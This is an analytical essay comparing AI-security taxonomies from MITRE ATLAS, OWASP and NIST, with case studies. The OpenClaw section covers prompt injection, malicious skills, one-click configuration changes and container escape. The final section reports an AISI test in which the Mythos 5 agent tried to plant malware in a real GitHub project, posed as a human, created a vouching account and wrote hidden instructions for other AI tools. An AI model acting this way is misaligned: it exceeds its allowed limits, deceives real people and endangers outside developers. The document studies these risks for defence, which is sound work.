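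A third-party index of the May 2026 release lists 101 techniques, almost certainly without sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together already totaled 140 six months earlier. MITRE's July release still has 16 tactics. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so a count without a version number is of little use.

They also credit a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, as well as more than 20 case studies. The sixteen organisations that contributed include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, along with five banks and a hospital operator, which have to defend the agents they use. ATLAS now draws on a broader group than the small one behind its first case studies in 2020, although most victims of attacks are still not involved.

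MITRE now tags entries by the kind of AI system they apply to (predictive, generative or agentic). A fourth tag, "Enterprise", covers more ordinary methods such as setting up web domains. Many older entries have all three AI tags. An agent can therefore be vulnerable to attacks on the model inside it as well as attacks on its tools and memory, and a team that reads only the entries unique to agents will miss some of these attacks.

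### A Top 10 for agents

OWASP released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The table lists the Top 10's entries next to the most similarly named threats in the February guide.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Closest threats in the February guide |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Intent breaking and goal manipulation |
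| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or borrowed authority | Privilege compromise; identity spoofing |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other component is already compromised when it arrives | None |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Unexpected code execution |
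| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious material stays in what the agent remembers | Memory poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Agent communication poisoning |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Cascading hallucination |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve or believe something because they trust the agent | Overwhelming the human in the loop; human manipulation |
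| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent behaves harmfully, sometimes without an attacker | Rogue agents; misaligned and deceptive behaviours |

The supply chain is the most important addition. The February guide had no separate threat for it, although agents depend heavily on tools and add-ons that strangers wrote. Two of the guide's threats, overloading an agent's resources and agent actions that nobody can trace afterwards, did not get their own entries. Poor tracing rarely causes an attack, so it fits awkwardly in a list of risks, but a company needs good records to tell which of the ten risks it has suffered.

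Like OWASP's list for language models, this one mixes causes with effects. In Microsoft's test of the email assistant, the attacker poisoned the assistant's memory (ASI06), which changed its goal (ASI01), and the assistant then used a legitimate email tool to leak messages (ASI02). OWASP uses EchoLeak, which already fitted four entries on the language model list, as an example of goal hijack.

The separate list for agents makes problems between agents much more visible. The list for language models has a single entry, excessive agency, for most of what can go wrong when a model acts. A team using that list as a checklist could deal with permissions and stop there. The agentic list also has entries for forged messages, faults that spread, and people who trust the agent too much. Removing permissions does not fully solve any of these problems.

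### MITRE investigates OpenClaw

Early in 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse four sets of findings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people share on a public registry.

MITRE published its report on February 9, six days after the last of the four. After ChatGPT appeared, MITRE had taken about a year to add techniques for language models. The table summarises each finding and lists the techniques from MITRE's mapping that fit it best.

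| Date | What happened | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| January 25 | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored credentials, and gave the agent orders through its chat window until they had full control of the container (the closed-off part of the computer) it ran in | Credentials from AI agent configuration; direct prompt injection |
| January 26 | Researchers shared a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside it, which could run any code on a user's computer | AI supply chain compromise; indirect prompt injection |
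| February 1 | A researcher built a web link that changed the agent's settings after one click, broke out of the container and took over the computer | Malicious link; modify AI agent configuration; escape to host |
| February 3 | HiddenLayer's researchers made a web page that imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers. The agent ran a script that planted lasting instructions and let the attacker send it new commands | Indirect prompt injection; AI agent context poisoning |

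The January 26 demonstration also showed that a popularity count is weak evidence that a skill can be trusted. The researchers exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

MITRE calls the four cases "incidents", but all of them came from security researchers. MITRE labels most of the techniques in its table "demonstrated". The exceptions include sending data out through an agent's tools and compromising AI software in the supply chain, both of which attackers had already used in real attacks.

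The report's most useful column lists weaknesses in OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw's memory stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of which to trust and no expiry date. A single agent could read untrusted material and take powerful actions. It could run destructive commands, such as deleting files, without anyone's approval, even when an old and untrusted memory had prompted them. ATLAS can hide the design decision that made an attack possible when it describes only what the attacker does, as it did with EchoLeak. In this report, MITRE listed the attacker's actions beside the design weaknesses, so a developer could see what to change.

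### The chokepoints

MITRE drew the attacks as a graph and looked for recurring techniques. It found three: prompt injection (direct or indirect), getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Defenders can block several attacks by blocking a step those attacks share.

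The method is sensible, but four demonstrations are not enough to say which techniques are "likeliest". They show what skilled researchers tried on a new and popular product in about ten days. A criminal might prefer a more routine attack, such as searching for open control panels and copying the keys.

Not every attack relied on prompt injection, either. The one-click attack of February 1 used cross-site request forgery, a familiar web flaw in which one site makes the user's browser send commands to another service, so even a perfect filter for malicious prompts would not have stopped it. The vulnerability it exploited is listed as CVE-2026-25253, like any other software flaw.

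Configuration looks like a more promising place to intervene. The attacker read OpenClaw's configuration in the January 25 case and changed it in the February 1 case. Changing it could turn off the requirement for a user to confirm dangerous actions. A developer could store keys elsewhere and prevent both the agent and web pages from changing safety settings. But MITRE listed the safeguards for "modify AI agent configuration" as "Still Under Investigation", as it did for malicious links and for escaping from the container. These three entries were probably unfinished because MITRE published within a week, which was better than waiting to complete them until most users had been exposed.

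MITRE also describes seven of the techniques as both new and "unique to OpenClaw", but it states that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. These statements contradict each other if taken literally. MITRE more likely meant that the seven techniques were new to ATLAS, because a technique that applied to only one product would belong in the CVE list.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

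Nguyen and colleagues published their comparison of security frameworks for groups of agents in March 2026, in response to a NIST request for information. They sorted 193 threats into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as injected instructions, poisoned memory and leaked data. The rest concern how agents use tools, how they prove their identity, how attackers can exploit trust, how developers arrange the workflow, when agents act and who monitors them, and how unpredictable agents are (non-determinism).

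Their examples are more concrete than most entries in the older taxonomies, especially on how human approval can fail. An approval screen might show "Schedule follow-up emails" when the action involves five tools, one of which searches 50,000 customer records. Some systems carry out an action if nobody responds within two hours, so an attacker can submit a request on Friday evening and have it run before anyone returns on Monday.

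Each of the 16 frameworks was scored on each of the 193 threats using a three-point scale, with an average of 2 set as the minimum expected. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Only five threats were not covered by any framework.

The scoring scale may explain how OWASP's work on agents could reach 65.3% overall when no framework covered a majority of any category. It probably runs from 1 to 3, so a framework that ignores a threat still gets one point. If 65.3% is a share of the maximum score, OWASP's average is:

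0.653 × 3 = 1.96

Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's score is (1.96 − 1) / 2 = 48%. On the same measure, the average framework scores about 12% for non-determinism and 17% for data leakage. If this reading is right, a buyer who sees "65.3% coverage" should not assume that OWASP deals with two-thirds of the threats.

How Nguyen and colleagues built the list also affects the scores. They told the AI that proposed threats to explain how each one differed from risks already documented for single models, including those in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. This kept the list focused on groups of agents but removed many of the threats that the older frameworks cover best, which may be why data leakage scored so badly even though every major taxonomy includes it. The scores measure how well a framework covers threats peculiar to groups of agents, which are only some of the threats a company has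 to deal with.

**Non-determinism** means that an agent may handle the same task differently each time. An agent that safely issues a refund in 20 tests might choose another sequence of steps on the 21st. This is a serious problem for testers, but it is not an attack, so even a good catalogue of attackers' methods would score badly on it.

### Checking the gaps against ATLAS

Nguyen and colleagues name four problems for which they found few established countermeasures. ATLAS already has entries that bear on three of them.

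They describe an attacker who controls an agent's decisions and so gets the effect of running code without exploiting a bug in any tool. "AI Agent Tool Invocation" covers much of this. MITRE has since added sub-techniques for malicious tools, including one in January 2026 for a user who invokes a poisoned tool and one in March for attackers who target tools in the supply chain. MITRE labels both "realized".

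MITRE has had entries for poisoned memory since autumn 2025. Nguyen and colleagues are particularly concerned about databases that several agents share. MITRE's description of lateral movement lists vector databases, which RAG systems use to find documents, among the places an attacker may move to. An analyst could therefore describe the poisoning of a shared database in ATLAS by combining two entries, but would have to know to look for both.

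Before the agent additions of 2025, ATLAS already included "LLM Prompt Self-Replication" (AML.T0061), for prompts that make a model copy them into its output and so reach other models. Prompt worms spread this way. Vendors and researchers have paid less attention to this spread between agents than to agents' tools. When Zenity described its contributions to the first ATLAS update of 2026, it listed an agent's tools, credentials, data and decisions as the new targets, but not its messages to other agents.

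Nguyen and colleagues include non-determinism in the form of diverging plans, which MITRE's matrix does not cover. MITRE defines every tactic by what an adversary is doing, so the matrix has no place for an agent that goes wrong by chance. It also has no place for the agent that passes on a wrong user number, unless someone caused the mistake deliberately.

The claim that taxonomies have not caught up with agents is therefore too broad, at least for ATLAS in 2026. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote about countermeasures, and these can come later than the names of attacks. MITRE had a name for changing an agent's configuration before it had a safeguard to recommend for OpenClaw, so a company can find its problem in ATLAS and still not know how to fix it.

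### NIST's draft and the term "super intelligence"

NIST's 2025 edition had two paragraphs on agents. NIST released a draft of its successor, SP 2400-102, on November 9, 2026, and the announcement describes the draft's focus as "attacks on Agentic SI Systems and corresponding mitigations". The draft sorts attacks along the same lines as the 2025 edition, so NIST has extended its existing method to agents.

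The draft has two indexes, one for attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agents. This could let users give a planted instruction different codes depending on whether it targets a chatbot or an agent, which the 2025 codes did not allow. The announcement does not list the new codes, so it does not show how finely NIST has divided these attacks.

NIST's web page for the draft by Vassilev and colleagues lists five of the 2025 edition's six authors, all but Hyrum Anderson. The abstract on that page does not mention agents, and the keywords still include "chatbot".

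"SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's new name for what it used to call AI. NIST uses the new name well beyond this draft, including as the title of its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last edited on September 30, 2026. The description of one picture on that page still refers to "different areas of AI".

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also uses the term, defining "SI agents" as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a specified goal. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but its definition sets no minimum level of ability, so an agent that books meeting rooms would qualify.

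In philosophy and AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. Readers familiar with that meaning could easily assume that the draft concerns only such systems and ignore it, although the attacks it classifies threaten ordinary office software. Lawyers also have to match NIST's "SI systems" with the "AI systems" in the EU's AI Act. These difficulties work against the document's stated purpose, which is still to establish "a common language".

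The second index could make attack counts harder to compare over time for anyone who already uses the codes. If indirect prompt injection appears in both indexes with different numbers, a company that recorded 40 such attacks under NISTAML.015 in 2025 might divide the next 40 between two codes. Its count under NISTAML.015 would then fall even though the number of attacks had not changed. A table that converts old codes to new ones would prevent this, and users can ask NIST for one until comments close on December 18.

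## 2026: the rankings are compared with recorded incidents and with spending

Counts of attacks began to affect the taxonomies in August 2026, when OWASP published the third edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. Members' votes alone had set the order of earlier editions, but this time OWASP also compared the vote with a large set of recorded incidents.

ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI. The project then built classifiers, programs that sort each record into a category. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to sort, so the other 1,075 (14%) did not count towards any risk. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to influence the decision.

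The vote still counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders argued that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the incident data to move an entry only where it differed greatly from the vote.

The table shows the new order. The descriptions of what changed come mostly from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), blog posts by two companies that sell security testing.

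| 2026 rank and name | 2025 rank | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | Now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that stay in an agent's memory |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Severity now depends on what a recipient could learn |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | Raised as companies moved from chatbots to agents |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | Now covers misplaced trust in model files and similar components |
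| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | Now covers tampering with fine-tuning |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | Now emphasises requests that cost an attacker little and the victim a lot |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | Raised because of the incidents |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7 | Previously system prompt leakage; now also covers tool descriptions and other material hidden from users |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Same scope |
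| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | Now covers software that automatically fetches links in a model's answer |

Improper output handling fell further in the rankings than any other entry, although the same edition widened it to cover the kind of fault seen in EchoLeak. Advait Patel, a security engineer who runs another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe".

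### How much the incidents could change

The following table illustrates the weighting with invented scores out of 100. They are not OWASP's figures.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Vote 75%, incidents 25% | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 41.25 | 57.5 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 40 | 10 | 32.5 | 25 |

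With OWASP's weights, misinformation ranks above vector weaknesses, although voters considered vector weaknesses more serious. Prompt injection stays first despite its tiny incident score, but it would fall to third with equal weights. Under OWASP's weights, incidents can shift the difference between two risks by at most 25 points, so they can't overturn a lead of more than 33.3 points in the vote, which is multiplied by 0.75 (0.75 × 33.3 = 25).

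The result also depends on OWASP having averaged scores rather than positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its average position would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Citadelo describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry near the top where the vote and the incidents fully agreed. If that means it was second in both, its average position would be 2 and it would come first on the list.

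OWASP therefore probably used scores that reflected the size of prompt injection's lead among voters, or its leaders used their judgement. Accounts of the process differ. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank, while Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason prompt injection kept first place. If Invicti is right, its first place depends on whether that explanation is true.

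### Two gaps, explained in opposite ways

OWASP calls its explanation the "defense effect". Its 2026 list, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, states, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates the danger of injection because companies are already paying to defend against it.

Misinformation had the widest gap, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. OWASP takes the incident count as a warning that voters had missed something, because a model's wrong answer can now trigger a tool or another agent. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical flaw that a coding assistant reported but that doesn't exist.

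Each explanation is plausible by itself, but using them together means that OWASP reads a high count as evidence of danger and a low count as evidence of good defences. No count could then show that voters were worrying too much. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the record. OWASP needs to explain why defences would keep one risk out of the record but not the other.

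The defense effect is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the edition, which advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model. Wilson told ReversingLabs that injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. The defense effect could still be real if companies fail to stop injections but limit the damage so well that nobody has anything to report. But many companies would need to have restricted their agents' permissions already, and excessive agency, the failure to restrict them, rose to third place partly because of the incidents.

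### What the databases record

Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and a successful attack may never be recorded. If a customer talks a shop's own chatbot into an undeserved refund, the shop can fix the chatbot quietly. It has little reason to publish a warning, because no other company runs that software. Many prompt injections would therefore be missing from OWASP's data even if nobody defended against them.

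Security researchers have complained about this use of the data for years. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015), from the maintainers of OSVDB, a rival to the CVE list, objected to a headline about a surge in SQL injection, an attack on databases. The headline relied on CVE data, which is not guaranteed to cover every publicly disclosed flaw.

The word "incident" can cover both attacks and newly discovered ways to attack. OWASP's round-up of early 2026, as Claw Times describes it, includes a flaw in the agent-building tool Flowise that attackers were actively exploiting. It also includes GrafanaGhost, a method someone had found for stealing data through indirect prompt injection. The Flowise entry is much stronger evidence of what attackers are doing.

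*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset about the same size as OWASP's, has 7,725 entries, some of them added automatically. There is no evidence that OWASP used it. It counts real attacks, published flaws, research demonstrations and red-team findings as incidents. Its listed sources include one entry for each of garak's probes and one for each of Promptfoo's red-team plugins. Toolmakers have organised many of those tests around OWASP's categories, so anyone who used the whole dataset to check OWASP's list would partly be comparing the list with itself. A careful analyst could avoid this by using the dataset's field that separates real attacks from research.

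### What happens when people read the advisories

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, provide a check on the defense effect. They searched GitHub's public security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms connected with language models and found 295. They removed advisories for packages that had little to do with language models, then drew 100 at random from the rest. Two people independently read each one and assigned it every category that applied from OWASP's 2025 list. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

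| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Prompt injection came third, far from missing the top ten. Developers of these packages faced the same attackers as everyone in OWASP's data and had much the same defences, so defence is unlikely to explain why the two results differ so much. The choice of sources and the labelling method are more likely explanations.

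The number of advisories counted under prompt injection depends on how they are labelled, because prompt injection usually leads to another fault. Of the 18 advisories that involved it, ten also involved improper output handling and ten involved excessive agency. Seven involved both, so at least 13 (10 + 10 − 7) had another label. If Shifat and colleagues had filed each of those only under the later fault, at most five would have remained under prompt injection.

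Ordinary advisories make this kind of filing likely because GitHub's format has no field that shows whether a language model was involved. One example is a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, a long-established CWE category, but the attack works through a prompt template, so a classifier that relied on the label would miss the prompt's role.

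The study also casts doubt on the misinformation count. None of the 100 advisories fitted that category, as one would expect, because a package's maintainer can rarely patch a wrong answer. Misinformation probably ranks high in OWASP's record mainly because of the database of AI harm. If so, the ranking depends on how many records OWASP took from each kind of source.

As an invented example, suppose 5,000 vulnerability records include 500 injections and no misinformation, while 1,000 harm records include ten injections and 400 cases of misinformation. When the records are combined, injection leads by 510 to 400. Adding a second harm database with the same counts puts misinformation ahead by 800 to 520, even though neither problem has become more common. OWASP could show whether its own ranking depends on the mix of sources by publishing a separate ranking for each one.

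Shifat and colleagues' sample covers only open-source packages, and its keyword search can miss advisories that never mention a language model. A hundred advisories are also too few to rank the rarer categories. Still, prompt injection was present in half of the excessive agency cases and in 10 of the 12 improper output handling cases. This overlap is a better argument for keeping prompt injection first than the defense effect is, because a developer who addresses prompt injection may prevent several other risks.

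### Data that would settle it

Attackers may also have easier options than prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP found in its round-up that many recent risks came from misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws. A criminal who finds an exposed control panel does not need prompt injection. If so, injection counts would be low because few people tried it, rather than because many tried and failed.

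| Explanation for the low count | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences work | Companies with and without defences face similar numbers of attempts, but those with defences suffer far fewer successful ones |
| Databases miss attacks | Companies' private incident reports contain a much larger share of injections than public databases do |
| Analysts file injections under their effects | The count rises sharply when people reread a sample of the 6,639 records and apply every suitable label |
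| Attackers prefer other methods | Attempts are rare even against companies with weak defences |

OWASP could reread the sample with little effort and without anyone's permission. The other tests need companies to share how many attempts they see, which few have a reason to do. Until someone collects these data, the defense effect is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't justify Citadelo's statement that exploitation of prompt injection in live systems is becoming "increasingly rare". A low total in one set of records doesn't show a trend, especially in attacks that never reached the databases.

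### Attackers who use AI

All of these counts concern AI systems as targets. Criminals also use AI to attack ordinary computers, and the best public data on this come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had.

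Most of the activity was preparation. Malware development was the most common use, at 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person posed, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so someone who wrote working malware could score zero if investigators found no victim. Adding the factors keeps evidence of intent and ability in the score, but the score no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed.

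The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the rise. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may exist because the score includes damage, and an attacker already inside a network can do more damage.

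The data come from one company's models and only from people it caught. Guru and colleagues also chose the accounts because they had enough detail to map, so the percentages do not describe attackers in general. Unlike OWASP's databases, however, the data show what attackers tried to do, including attempts that led to no published flaw.

In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation in which its programming agent, Claude Code, did most of the work. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, and it chose its next steps with human input at only a few key moments. The operation received the maximum risk score of 100, but its 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics looked much like the records of many medium-risk accounts. Across the whole dataset, the number of techniques was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.27 (1 would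 be a perfect match).

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that ATT&CK had no code for orchestration in which an agent links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. The mapping alone could not have revealed this gap, because Guru and colleagues recorded activity as ATT&CK techniques. All 13,873 observations therefore fitted ATT&CK, and anything without a code was not counted. They noticed the gap because they also scored the accounts and closely examined the one with the highest score.

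Whether ATT&CK needs such a code depends on who uses it. An AI company can read the attacker's prompts and see that an agent is directing the attack. The victim sees only logins and copied files, which might look the same if a person had typed the commands, except perhaps for their speed. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, point out that most of the AI use in Anthropic's data happened on attackers' own machines, where defenders cannot see it. They work for Vectra AI, which sells tools for detecting intruders inside networks, but their point is sound. Defenders also could not see attackers training a copy of Proofpoint's filter.

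Guru and colleagues proposed new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE in June. The October version of ATT&CK added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The timing does not prove that Anthropic's report led to any of these additions. The additions were probably small, because the total for company networks rose only from 222 techniques in April to 227 in October, with four more sub-techniques.

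Anyone who repeats the study will have trouble comparing the new results with the old ones. Defense evasion was the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, used by 84% of the accounts, but in April 2026 MITRE split it into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment. A new count could therefore show the largest category shrinking even if attackers behaved the same way as before.

Lists of attacks on AI can describe only part of such an operation. If the spies tricked Claude into breaking its rules, NIST's misuse category covers the trick but not the break-ins that followed, which belong in ATT&CK. OWASP's advice to application developers is little help to a government office whose attacker is using somebody else's AI. An organisation that wants to prepare for both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI needs ATT&CK as well as a list for AI.

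### Whether the lists steer money

OWASP says that teams "spend real money holding off" injection but gives no amount. There is plenty of evidence that security companies use the lists in their marketing, but much less that a change in a list makes customers spend differently.

Companies drew noticeably different lessons from the 2026 edition:

| Company | What it sells | Lesson drawn from the list |
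|---|---|---|
| Akamai | A firewall for AI, among other products | Detect attackers early, while they are probing the system |
| Citadelo | Penetration testing | Have an outside team attack your AI assistant |
| FusionAuth | Login and identity software | Spend less on protecting the model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach |
| Zenity | Security for AI agents | Start with excessive agency |

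Meiri (2026) gave Akamai's lesson in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article published within two weeks of the list that includes the firewall among its key points. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth gave the third lesson in comments to ReversingLabs, and Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury gave the fourth in an announcement by OWASP (2026).

Some of this advice may be good. Hayes's recommendation follows directly from OWASP's instruction to build a system in which nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. But FusionAuth would shift spending away from the model's inputs, which prompt filters screen, while other sponsors and supporters sell those filters. If every company can use the same list to justify its own product, the list may help them all make sales without helping buyers choose between them.

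OWASP also gives vendors more direct help. Its September announcement introduced an expanded AI Security Solutions Directory, where readers can explore the market under headings for generative AI, agents and red teaming. The announcement also named four new sponsors (F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo) and included praise for the project from several security companies. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions the company's Gold sponsorship. SC Media produced its article on the new ranking in partnership with OWASP.

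A directory arranged by OWASP's categories could well influence purchases, since a buyer who starts there will compare products under those headings. Showing that it does would require data on which products buyers chose after using it. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in its first 48 hours, which shows strong interest, but the people who download such documents include sales staff and consultants as well as customers.

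People whose companies sell security products also help write the taxonomies. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Zenity supplied agent techniques to ATLAS before Bargury recommended that companies start with excessive agency. Contributors to the April edition of MITRE's ATT&CK included staff of ESET, Sophos, Palo Alto Networks and many other security companies, though also people from three banks and the US government's cybersecurity agency. Security companies see attacks on thousands of customers, so the catalogue would be much worse without their help. But they may be more likely to notice and report attacks that their products can detect. Nothing in the 2026 ranking proves such a bias, and excessive agency rose again even though its main remedy can cost nothing.

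There is better evidence that a taxonomy can shape products. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud and colleagues examined the detection rules of security products that watch individual computers. Vendors had labelled their rules with ATT&CK techniques, and organisations were using coverage of those techniques to judge their security. But two products that covered the same technique did not consistently detect the same threats, and many techniques were impractical to detect with a rule. A customer who pays more for higher coverage may therefore not be better protected.

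Anthropic's response is one of the clearest examples of a taxonomy directing defensive work. Staff used the mapping to find which ATT&CK techniques went with high risk scores, and the company then expanded its detection systems to look for them. It also had to develop signals for behaviour that ATT&CK did not describe. The only source for this is Anthropic's account of its own work.

### Influence or imitation

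Lists often change because the market has already changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most language-model applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents had become the norm by 2026. That shift would raise both the rank of excessive agency and sales of tools that control agents. If those sales double next year, people will credit the new rank with some purchases that companies would have made anyway.

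Earlier lists may also influence the vote. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, and practitioners have spent three years reading guides, running tests and buying products that put it first. Many would rank it first for good reasons, but some may do so because they have learned the order. Since the vote carries three-quarters of the weight, earlier rankings can help keep the order the same.

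But Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that most security professionals who hear OWASP's advice to contain the damage will add another approval step or policy engine. He would prefer systems that notice failures quickly and adapt, and argues that restricting an agent too much can stop it from finding and repairing its own security gaps. If he is right about how they will respond, the advice will increase spending on controls, even though the simplest way to follow it is to give the agent less access.

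Spending on improper output handling could show how much OWASP's list influences companies. The risk fell from fifth to last without any reported improvement in output handling, so companies had no obvious reason to cut spending on it except the rank. Researchers could compare firms that plan their security from the list with similar firms that do not. If the first group cut this part of its budget by 30% in the following year and the second by 5%, the difference of 25 percentage points would be good evidence that the list led firms to cut spending they should have kept.

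OWASP could collect some of this information itself by asking voters how much their employer spent on each risk and whether it sells a remedy. If buyers and sellers ranked the risks in a similar order, the concern about vendors' influence on the vote would be much weaker.

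## 2026: harmful actions that no attacker asked for

Anthropic had banned the owners of the 832 accounts in its study for malicious activity. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project although nobody had told it to. AISI is a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities.

AISI challenged seven models to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capability. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment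 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route into the network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found a test machine that contacted GitHub, and tried to put malware for that machine to download in a GitHub project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious change, emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user, and created another account to vouch for the change. AISI also found hidden instructions that the agent had written for other people's AI coding tools.

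A maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour, but nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. AISI admits that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen this kind of deception aimed at real people before. The testers' mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because in some runs agents went after real targets even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

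### Mistake or misalignment

Mythos 5 described the maintainers as "personas" who were part of the exercise. Anyone recording the cause of the incident has to decide how much weight to give that description. If the model lacked information, better instructions might be enough. But AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given", and a model that ignores good evidence about those limits has a more serious problem than missing information.

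Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the attack with simulated tools. During a long task, software periodically replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the situation.

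After about four additions, Mythos 5's answers usually described the attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25. The plain prohibition had far more effect than facts from which the model could have inferred the same rule.

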